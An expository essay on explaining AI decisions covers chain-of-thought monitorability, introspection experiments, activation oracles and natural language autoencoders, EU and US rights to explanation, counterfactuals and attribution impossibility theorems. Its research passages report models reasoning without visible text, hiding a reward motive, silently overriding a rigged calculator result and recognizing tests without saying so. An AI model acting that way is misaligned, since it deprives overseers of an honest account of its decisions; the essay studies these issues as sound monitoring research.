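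The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Safety researchers say that Astra reasons less in visible text, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his co-authors asked developers to report such changes. Pachocki now writes, in a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

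Some of the causes are hard to avoid because they also make models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that should make a model's written reasoning less informative, solving problems without it and controlling what it contains. Models that predict text more accurately after their initial training are better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some design changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, can increase its control over its reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect the combined effect to make more intelligent models harder to monitor.

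A language model that judges loan applications might discuss the applicant's income and then their debt in its chain of thought before recommending a refusal. If the model can't weigh the two without writing, that text is probably part of how it decided. If it can reach the refusal in a single pass, it may have decided before writing the first word, and may have discussed income and debt only because such recommendations usually do. The text could be identical in both cases. A chain of thought that the model didn't need is no better evidence of how it decided than an explanation requested afterwards.

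A model's written reasoning may still be a good record of how it solved a long problem. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Unfortunately, many decisions about people are probably among these tasks. A loan refusal takes far fewer steps than a mathematical proof, and the applicant is much more likely to want it explained.

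Training can also directly make a model's chain of thought less reliable. If graders see the chain of thought and penalize the model for something in it, the model may learn to leave that out without changing its behavior. The safety research group Redwood Research says in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic made this mistake with Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. It is unclear how much harm this did, but the mistake is a reason to trust that model's written reasoning less.

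### Can a model report what is happening inside it?

A model that hasn't written down how it reached an answer would need some form of introspection to explain it afterwards, and the evidence that models can introspect is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first had some access to itself that the records didn't provide. Song and colleagues found no sign of such access when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

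Some experiments compare what models say about themselves with what they do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, October 2025) used a method called concept injection, in which the researcher adds the pattern of activations for a concept to a model while it processes something unrelated, then asks whether it notices anything unusual. The researcher knows which concept was added and can therefore check the model's report. In some trials the models named the concept, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best. Lindsey concluded that models have a limited, functional form of introspective awareness, but could not tell how far this applies under natural conditions.

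A model can give a correct answer without detecting anything about its own state. Adding the pattern for "ocean", for example, may simply make the model more likely to output the word "ocean". Lindsey therefore also requires a report to depend on the state it describes, and to come from an internal representation of that state rather than a direct translation of it into words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies these criteria to a stricter task, in which researchers inject a change at one of several positions, or at none, and the model has to say where. Making a concept's word more likely wouldn't help much here, because the position is unrelated to the concept. The study finds evidence against a direct route from the change to the answer, but only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state.

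In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected one of nine concepts earlier in the conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about it. From the model's response, they could recover up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept it was, out of the log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits needed to identify it with certainty. The signal was hidden, so a researcher who only read the replies might have concluded that the model had noticed nothing.

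*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that all this falls short of introspection. To count as introspection, a report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and must come from a representation of those states. In one test, researchers made the input unusual without injecting anything into the models' activations. The models' reports seemed to track whether something was unusual, not whether anyone had changed their activations.

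The disagreement is partly about definitions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* accepts detecting something unusual as the first stage of introspection, while *Can LLMs Introspect?* requires evidence that the model monitors its own state. Under either definition, explaining a decision takes much more than noticing an injected concept. To tell an applicant why it recommended a refusal, a model would have to identify which of the many things active inside it caused that recommendation. Models often fail to report something much simpler. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which a simple classifier could predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct, while the model's stated confidence gave almost no information about this.

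### A second model that reads the first

An activation oracle tries to recover such information without relying on the studied model's account of itself. In the usual design, described in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers give a copy of the model a prompt with placeholder tokens, followed by a question in plain English. They insert activations from the original model in place of the placeholders and train the copy to answer correctly.

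The training needs questions with known answers, such as what text the original model was reading. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million examples. For the smallest of its four models, training took only 10 hours on one high-end chip, and the finished oracles could also read altered versions of the original models without further training. These oracles learned from activations at three depths in the network. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer design by Choi and colleagues that takes activations from every layer.

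An oracle is itself a language model, so it can also produce plausible sentences that aren't true. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites a test of some released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Asking the same question several times and keeping only the answers that mostly agree reduces invented answers, though an oracle can be consistently wrong. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* points out that a concept can be present in the activations even if the oracle can't put it into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't show that it is absent.

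The deeper difficulty is that researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this at Anthropic. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a written explanation. Another copy sees only that explanation and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for close matches, so nobody has to know in advance what the activation represents. The score is

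1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text that the model had been reading, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could score highly by developing a private code, in which the words don't mean what they seem to mean. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

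The researchers also tested whether the explanations described something that affected the output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the explanation to fit a mouse, then used the second copy to turn both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activations, it ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This could have worked merely by making the word "mouse" more likely. In a better test, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, it gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention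 any particular number.

A model's ordinary answer can also mislead readers about how the model reached it. Claude had to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a reader would assume that the figure came from the tool. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and a separate trace of its internal features supported this.

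The method has also found signs that a model recognized it was being tested without writing that it had. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check these figures directly, but the signs became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as they should if the explanations reflect something real. In another experiment, an automated investigator looked for a motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with these explanations and in less than 3% with other tools.

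The explanations contain many false details. One described a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether a particular claim was true. These findings come from claims about the text, which the researchers could check. They may not hold for claims about what the model was planning or suspected, which are the ones people most want to verify.

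The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens to explain the activation at a single token. It requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a commercial chatbot can't use it and still have only the text the chatbot produces.

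## Fitting explanations to audiences and institutions

A bank that refuses someone a loan may have to give reasons, keep a record and let somebody else reconsider the case, but it doesn't have to describe what happened in the loan officer's brain. Wischmeyer thinks lawmakers can build on experience with such requirements when they regulate AI. On this view, they should aim to give the people involved information that suits their part in the decision, rather than full disclosure of a system's workings, which few of them could use.

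### People are partly opaque too

Wischmeyer illustrates how opaque people are by quoting the novelist Stanisław Lem, who described every human being as a device that others can use without knowing its algorithm. Wischmeyer also quotes the researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz, who point out that explaining a computer's decision doesn't require following every bit through the machine, just as explaining a person's decision doesn't require following signals through their neurons.

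Lawyers deal with the opacity of human decisions partly by requiring reasons, which Wischmeyer distinguishes from causes. An official may have refused a permit partly because of a bad night's sleep, but the refusal letter has to cite a rule and the facts that fall under it. If the facts are wrong, the applicant can win an appeal without learning about the bad night. Duties to give reasons apply mainly to public authorities, but Wischmeyer thinks they could serve the same purposes for private companies. Wischmeyer adds that both reasons and causal explanations work only within an institutional framework, such as a court that can hear the appeal.

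Some legal instruments already treat algorithms in this way. Under French rules that Wischmeyer cites, a public authority must tell people, in an intelligible form, how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which data it used, where the data came from, how it weighted the data where appropriate, and what operations it carried out. The authority may withhold legally protected secrets. Expert inspection is another instrument. The insurer Munich Re and the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence examined the data, algorithms, statistical models and computer systems of a start-up that detects fraudulent online payments. The start-up passed and received an offer of insurance, and no customer had to understand its model. Wischmeyer regards an individual's right to information as only one part of a larger set of rules about who learns what. Companies have some claim to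 secrecy, but Wischmeyer thinks it will hardly ever justify withholding everything.

Rules like these could apply to a decision tree, to Kimi K3 or to a design not yet invented. They can cover every model more easily than any technical method can, but only because they leave somebody else to find out what the model did. That can be hard, and Wischmeyer mentions cases in which forensic experts from IBM and Tesla could not work out why their companies' systems had malfunctioned.

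The comparison with people has other weaknesses. Judges have some idea how other people think, which helps them guess where an official might have gone wrong. A careless official also affects only the cases they handle, whereas a bank may use the same faulty model for all its customers. In one respect, though, a program is easier to test than a person. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a case with one fact changed as often as they like, but a loan officer asked to decide a case again would remember the first decision.

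### One refused loan, several questions

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity and argues that what people need to know depends on their role, because what they have to do determines which information is relevant.

Suppose a bank's program works like the toy lending neuron. It subtracts twice the applicant's debt from their income and recommends a loan only if the result is above zero. According to the bank's records, one applicant has an income of €50,000 and debts of €30,000. The result is −€10,000, so the bank refuses the loan. A real program would use many more facts, and the applicant wouldn't know the rule.

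In Zednik's example of a lending program, the clerk who enters the figures needs to know what to type and which output to pass on. A clerk who doesn't know whether to enter the day or the year of birth first will get a meaningless result. The employee who makes the final decision needs to know how to interpret the output, for example that a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk.

When a bank's program refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know which facts counted against them. An auditor needs to know whether the program treats a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk, which a single refusal is unlikely to show. If the program does, its developer has to find and change the internal variables responsible. Earlier borrowers may also have questions, because the program learned from their repayments and the bank may still hold their data.

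Zednik sorts these questions using a scheme that David Marr devised for explaining how minds and brains process information. Explaining *what* a system does means saying which outputs follow from which inputs, which is mostly what the clerk needs. Explaining *why* it does so means saying what those inputs and outputs stand for in the world and what real pattern connects them, which matters to the decision-maker, the applicant and the auditor. Developers also need to know *how* the program gets from inputs to outputs. Marr's scheme also covers *where* in the machinery this happens.

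Several of these people can therefore get what they need by looking at the world the system learned from, without looking inside the system. Zednik illustrates this with an old and probably untrue story about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It learned to recognize the weather instead, because all the friendly tanks in its training photographs stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks stood under cloud. A heat map that highlighted the clouds would have warned a commander not to trust the network, even though it wouldn't have shown how the network detected them.

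One technique can serve several roles. Zednik points out that a heat map can also help a clerk find a wrongly entered value, or show a developer which parts of an image the program could ignore. But the refused loan shows why a single explanation is unlikely to satisfy everyone. "The weight on debt is −2" is useful to the developer, but the applicant would learn more from "we think you owe €30,000".

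A person's role is only a rough guide to the explanation they need, because two people in the same role can want different things. A loan applicant who accepts a refusal wants to know what to change before applying again, while one who thinks the bank made a mistake needs evidence for an appeal. The most important European court judgment on the subject concerns the second applicant's need.

### A €10 phone contract

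In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a contract worth €10 a month to a customer known in the court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK this information. The firm objected that this would reveal a trade secret, and lost in court in 2019. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already told CK enough.

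The firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also disclosed a score that suggested very good credit, although the actual assessment had treated CK as unable to afford €10 a month. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by that court thought CK should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer. The court feared that companies could give false information without such a check. It asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required.

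In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision process worked and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The main purpose is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

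The Court ruled that a company can't comply merely by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because a person couldn't readily understand either. An invented reason would also fail, because it would not describe the procedure that the company "actually applied".

The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. It suggests telling them how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude the right to this information whenever a trade secret is at stake.

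This arrangement is close to Wischmeyer's approach, because the person affected gets an explanation they can understand and an official can examine the details. It also provides much more than some courts used to require. Wischmeyer reports that in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted brief, abstract statements about how a credit score worked, without detailed information about the individual case.

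### Other rights to an explanation

The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a score counts as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Górski 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). Two newer EU laws don't require the decision to be solely automated.

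| Law | When it applies | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and expected consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
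| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 places the duty to explain on the organization that uses the AI system, not the company that built it. An employer who rejects a candidate based on the output of a high-risk hiring program would have to explain the program's role, even if a manager made the final choice. The employer would also have to explain the main elements of the decision, so describing the program's internal calculations would not be enough by itself.

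Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive does. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the directive's provisions apply from 20 November 2026, so refused borrowers can use their right under the directive sooner than some other people can use Article 86.

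In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the systems that Article 86 covers now start in December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay may not apply to it directly. But it depends on how the Act classifies systems as high-risk, and it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before those rules take effect.

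The United States has no general right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that lenders must, however, give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that this duty applies even when a lender says its model is too complex to explain. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the legal duty remained. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 will require explanations of consequential decisions more generally.

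### Counterfactuals as a remedy

The Court of Justice suggests giving people a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues proposed partly to help people contest decisions. Such explanations have legal advantages because an applicant can understand one without mathematics, a company can produce one without publishing its formula, and a court with access to the model can check one by running the model again. In the case of the refused loan, the bank would have approved it if the debts had been below €25,000, and would also have approved it if the income had been above €60,000.

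Wischmeyer points out limits that Wachter and colleagues themselves acknowledged. Counterfactuals may not be enough for someone who needs to know how a system works, and they don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess it for racial bias.

These limits are more serious for someone who wants to appeal, as Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They distinguish recourse, which is advice about how to succeed next time, from information that gives someone grounds to demand that a past decision be reversed. Recourse should mention things people can change, such as their savings, but evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as their race or age. One counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

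Suppose the applicant owes €20,000, but the bank's records still include a loan they have repaid. If the bank tells them that debts below €25,000 would have been acceptable, they will notice the error at once. If it tells them that they needed an income above €60,000, they will learn nothing about the error and may start looking for a better job. Huang and Grote use a very similar case and point out that nothing ensures the applicant will get the more useful statement about debt. It would be simpler and more reliable for the bank to show people its records about them and ask whether the records are correct.

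The number of statements needed to check for discrimination grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. With one alternative value for each, three characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. The company also has a motive to choose statements that reveal nothing embarrassing, a practice that Huang and Grote, following other researchers, call "explanation hacking".

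Some counterfactuals are useful only to people with the right background knowledge. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. Besides knowing that a better test score would have led to an interview, Behm had to connect the low score with the disorder and show that the disorder didn't affect the work.

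In one medical example, a model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But the patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron, so the usual pattern may not apply. The patient can challenge the prediction on these grounds only if they know about both iron and thalassemia.

Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. This would make it harder for the company to hide an awkward answer. It would also cost more than sending an automatic letter, so counterfactuals would lose much of their original appeal. Each answer also reveals something about the model. For the toy lending rule, the two thresholds of €25,000 and €60,000 are enough to reconstruct the whole formula,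 if the person guesses that it is a simple weighted sum. Reconstructing a real model would take many more questions, but Huang and Grote accept that companies would have to limit the questions to protect secrets and other people's data.

### Was the refusal wrong?

A bank's explanation of its decision can satisfy the law and still leave the applicant unable to tell whether the bank made a mistake. Several papers published in 2026 raise this objection, although they differ on the remedy.

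*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. Rudin makes a similar objection. Both are fair criticisms of LIME but too broad to apply to all post hoc methods. The paper also objects that legal rights to an explanation, as lawmakers usually frame them, don't require the explanation to be faithful. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment partly addresses this, since companies must now explain the procedure they actually applied, but the applicant may be unable to check that they have done so.

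A more fundamental argument comes from Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. It applies even if the explanation is true. They compare the decision that a bank makes with the decision that the facts would justify by the bank's own standards:

actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

justified decision: approve if p(x) > τ

Here x stands for the true facts about the applicant and x̃ for the facts in the bank's records. p is the real probability that someone with a given set of facts will repay, p̂ is the model's estimate of it, and τ is the bank's chosen threshold. The applicant has grounds for an appeal if applying τ to p(x) and to p̂(x̃) gives different decisions. An explanation of the model describes p̂ but not p, so it can't show on its own that the model was wrong.

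Applicants could try to fill this gap with common sense. Suppose someone with an income of €50,000 and debts of €25,100 learns that they would have got the loan with debts of €24,900. It seems absurd to treat two such similar people differently, and if it is, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it might be the approval. LIME has a similar problem. If it shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, the model's estimates are probably wrong for some similar applications, but correcting them might still leave this applicant below the threshold.

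Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of these results for counterfactuals, LIME and the if-then rules produced by Anchors. If such an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, the conflict shows at best that the model makes an error "somewhere" close to the applicant. Most models make such errors, so this is a weak reason to reverse any particular decision. The argument doesn't apply to appeals on ethical grounds, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. An applicant who can show that the bank would have approved them if they were white may have a strong case even if the model's prediction was accurate.

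Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence for showing that a prediction was mistaken. The simplest is an error in the records, where x̃ differs from x in the formulas above. The applicant can ask the bank to run the model again with the right figure. In the refused loan, changing the debt from €30,000 to €20,000 changes the result from −€10,000 to €10,000 and reverses the decision.

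The bank could also report what equally good models would have decided. As with Rudin's Rashomon sets, such models can disagree about particular people. Suppose that the bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. If refusal was justified, 30 models were wrong, and if approval was justified, 70 were. Either way, at least 30% of the models made a mistake. In general, the share that must be wrong is at least

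min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This shows that the bank has little reason to be confident in the refusal, though it doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake. Agreement among the models is less informative, because even if all 100 refuse and the minimum is zero, they could all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the model never considered. A student accused of using AI to cheat could show earlier drafts of the essay, and a loan applicant could produce a contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions make the best possible use of it. A bank usually has no model that can handle every document an applicant might bring, so in practice someone has to discuss the new evidence with the applicant.

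Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence, because it gives them the right to express their point of view and requires companies to correct inaccurate data. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment clearly supports telling people which data a company used. Reading the GDPR as also granting a right to the outputs of 100 alternative models is much bolder, and providing them would be expensive.

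Górski also objects that most people can't use technical explanations. Górski calls the result "regulatory fiction", meaning that companies formally comply with the law without helping anyone. When researchers showed lawyers text in which a program had highlighted the words that mattered most, the lawyers weren't sure how to interpret it. Average weights can also mislead. Income may carry half the weight in a model overall, even if credit history decided a particular applicant's case.

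Górski wants companies to provide a justification that sets out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the decision. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet a similar standard. A justification would give applicants something to dispute, as Wischmeyer's reasons do.

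A bank could justify a refusal convincingly with reasons that played no part in the decision. "Your debts were more than half your income" would be a sensible reason even if the program had refused the applicant because of their address. Human officials can rationalize their decisions in the same way, but that doesn't justify making it easier. The applicant may not need to see how the model works, but somebody who can examine it has to check that the reasons given were the real ones.

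### Information for the people who buy AI

Hospitals have to decide whether to buy a predictive tool and whether to keep using it, and an explanation of one patient's risk score doesn't help much with either decision. A US rule addressed this by requiring information about the tool as a whole, Healthcare Dive reported when the government finalized the rule.

From January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software had to provide 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied with the software, such as a sepsis alarm. These included who developed and funded the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

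The government is now ending both duties. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology finalized its HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026, and the change takes effect on 28 December. The office argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already cover the safety and fairness of algorithms. When it proposed the rule, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, as Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports.

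A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, and some pointed out that their main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose tools, buy them and check that they are safe, not clinicians. Zednik describes this kind of difference between roles. A committee deciding whether a tool suits its own patients can use details of the training data that a doctor on a night shift may have no use for. Doctors ignored the cards, but that is therefore weak evidence that the cards were useless, though it would be good to know how often the committees read them. Many of these tools also fall outside federal medical device review, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule.

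Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, but small ones will probably find it harder to insist. The change also shows that a regulator can make one form of disclosure compulsory for a whole industry and then abolish it less than two years after it takes effect.

Institutions can sometimes find problems without any explanation of the model. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps to decide whether the public insurer will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. They may have seen evidence that the AI lacked, so some of these reversals may not indicate errors by the model. But a difference that large is a good reason to investigate, and anyone with a record of both decisions could have found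 it.

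## What has been proved about the limits of explanation

Better methods may fix some of these faults, but others arise from any simplification of a model. Wachter and colleagues, in a passage that Wischmeyer cites, informally described a three-way trade-off between how closely an explanation approximates the model, how easy it is to understand and how wide a range of cases it covers. Improving one of these tends to worsen the others.

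The model with two signs shows how this works. It gives risks of 0.10 with neither sign, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.90 with both. The narrow fit, with weights of 0.70 and 0.60, is right for anyone with at least one sign but wrong for people with neither. The equal-weight fit, with weights of 0.45 and 0.35, covers everybody but is off by 0.125 for each person. Adding a term for having both signs makes the formula exact for everybody and only slightly harder to read. With 30 features, however, an exact formula might need terms for the pairs and for any of the 4,060 possible groups of three.

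This was only an observation, but since 2022 several researchers have proved theorems about parts of it. Some of these theorems are weaker than the papers' summaries suggest.

### No simple approximation is accurate everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, first showed that eight popular methods have the same basic design. The eight include LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients. Each looks for a simple model g that imitates the original model f on altered versions of the case x₀:

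g* = the g in G that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)

G is the set of simple models allowed, here weighted sums. ξ is a random alteration of the case, and ℓ is a penalty for differences between f and g. The methods differ only in the alterations, which define the neighbourhood, and in the penalty. For example, LIME and Kernel SHAP compare the outputs of f and g, while Integrated Gradients compares their gradients. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit this description, so the results below don't cover them.

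The theorem concerns the smallest worst-case error that any of the simple models can achieve over all possible inputs:

d = min over g in G of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. This is because the explanation is one of the simple models, and every simple model has a worst error of at least d. The explanation therefore errs by at least d on some input, and its largest error is at least d in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

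In the two-sign example, d is 0.125 if ℓ is the plain difference between the two risks. For any weighted sum, the values for "both" and "neither" must add up to the same total as the values for "A alone" and "B alone". The true risks add up to 1.00 for the first pair and 0.50 for the second. Errors on the four combinations must account for this gap of 0.50, so at least one error must be 0.125 or more. The equal-weight fit spreads the error evenly over all four combinations, while the narrow fit puts all of it on people with neither sign.

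Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first choosing a neighbourhood. Their experiments support this. The researchers trained a neural network on World Health Organization data to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the facts that each method ranked as least important. If a ranking is good, the prediction should barely change. When they set these facts to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and a variant that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input did best.

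The theorem has an exception when the model is itself a weighted sum, because d is then zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this exception to choose between methods, reasoning that a method should at least recover a model that is already simple. For the toy lending neuron, with an income of 50 and a debt of 20, the gradients are 1 and −2, which are the neuron's weights. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 50 and −40, the weights multiplied by the inputs. Han and colleagues prefer the gradients for inputs that vary continuously. An applicant might reasonably prefer Integrated Gradients, because it shows how much their own debt counted against them.

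The theorem also doesn't show how common the bad inputs are. If the hospital never runs its model on people with neither sign, the narrow fit's error of 0.50 will never mislead anyone. Someone could still use a different simple explanation in each neighbourhood, provided they keep track of where each one holds.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Choosing a neighbourhood doesn't help if the method also depends on what the model does far away. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) proved a theorem about attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate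 function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their users generally consider advantages.

A model with a single feature shows the problem. If the baseline is 0 and the case is 1, completeness alone fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), however the model behaves between those two values.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
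|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls through 1 at x = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Falls from 1 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then follows f(x) = x | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

If the feature increases slightly from 1, the first model's output rises and the second model's output falls twice as fast. The feature's attribution is 1 in both models, so someone who sees only the attribution can't tell them apart. The third model behaves exactly like the first near the case, but the feature's attribution there is zero. So increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not increase the output, and a feature with zero attribution may still affect it.

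In a study cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule for cancer trials made no difference to patients' survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values couldn't guarantee this conclusion, not that it was false.

The general result needs two assumptions. The features must be able to take many values, with some of the baseline lying outside the range the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions that bend elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Now suppose someone uses an attribution to judge whether a model's output is rising or falling. Let sensitivity be the probability that they recognize a falling model, and specificity the probability that they recognize a rising one, each for the model on which they do worst. Then

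specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches this limit, with a 0.5 probability of being right about each model. As the table shows, nobody can do better, because a person who answers "falling" with probability t when the attribution is 1 will be right about the second model with probability t and about the first with probability 1 − t. The harder part of the proof is to show that such pairs of models always exist. Bilodeau and colleagues do this by fixing the model's behaviour near the case and changing it elsewhere, which lets them give the attribution any value they choose.

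The "no better than guessing" result applies to the worst case, which might rarely occur in trained networks. The researchers therefore tested trained networks on eight datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 cases. They found the right answers by varying one feature at a time within a range around its actual value and recording the output. Then they checked whether the attributions predicted which direction would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

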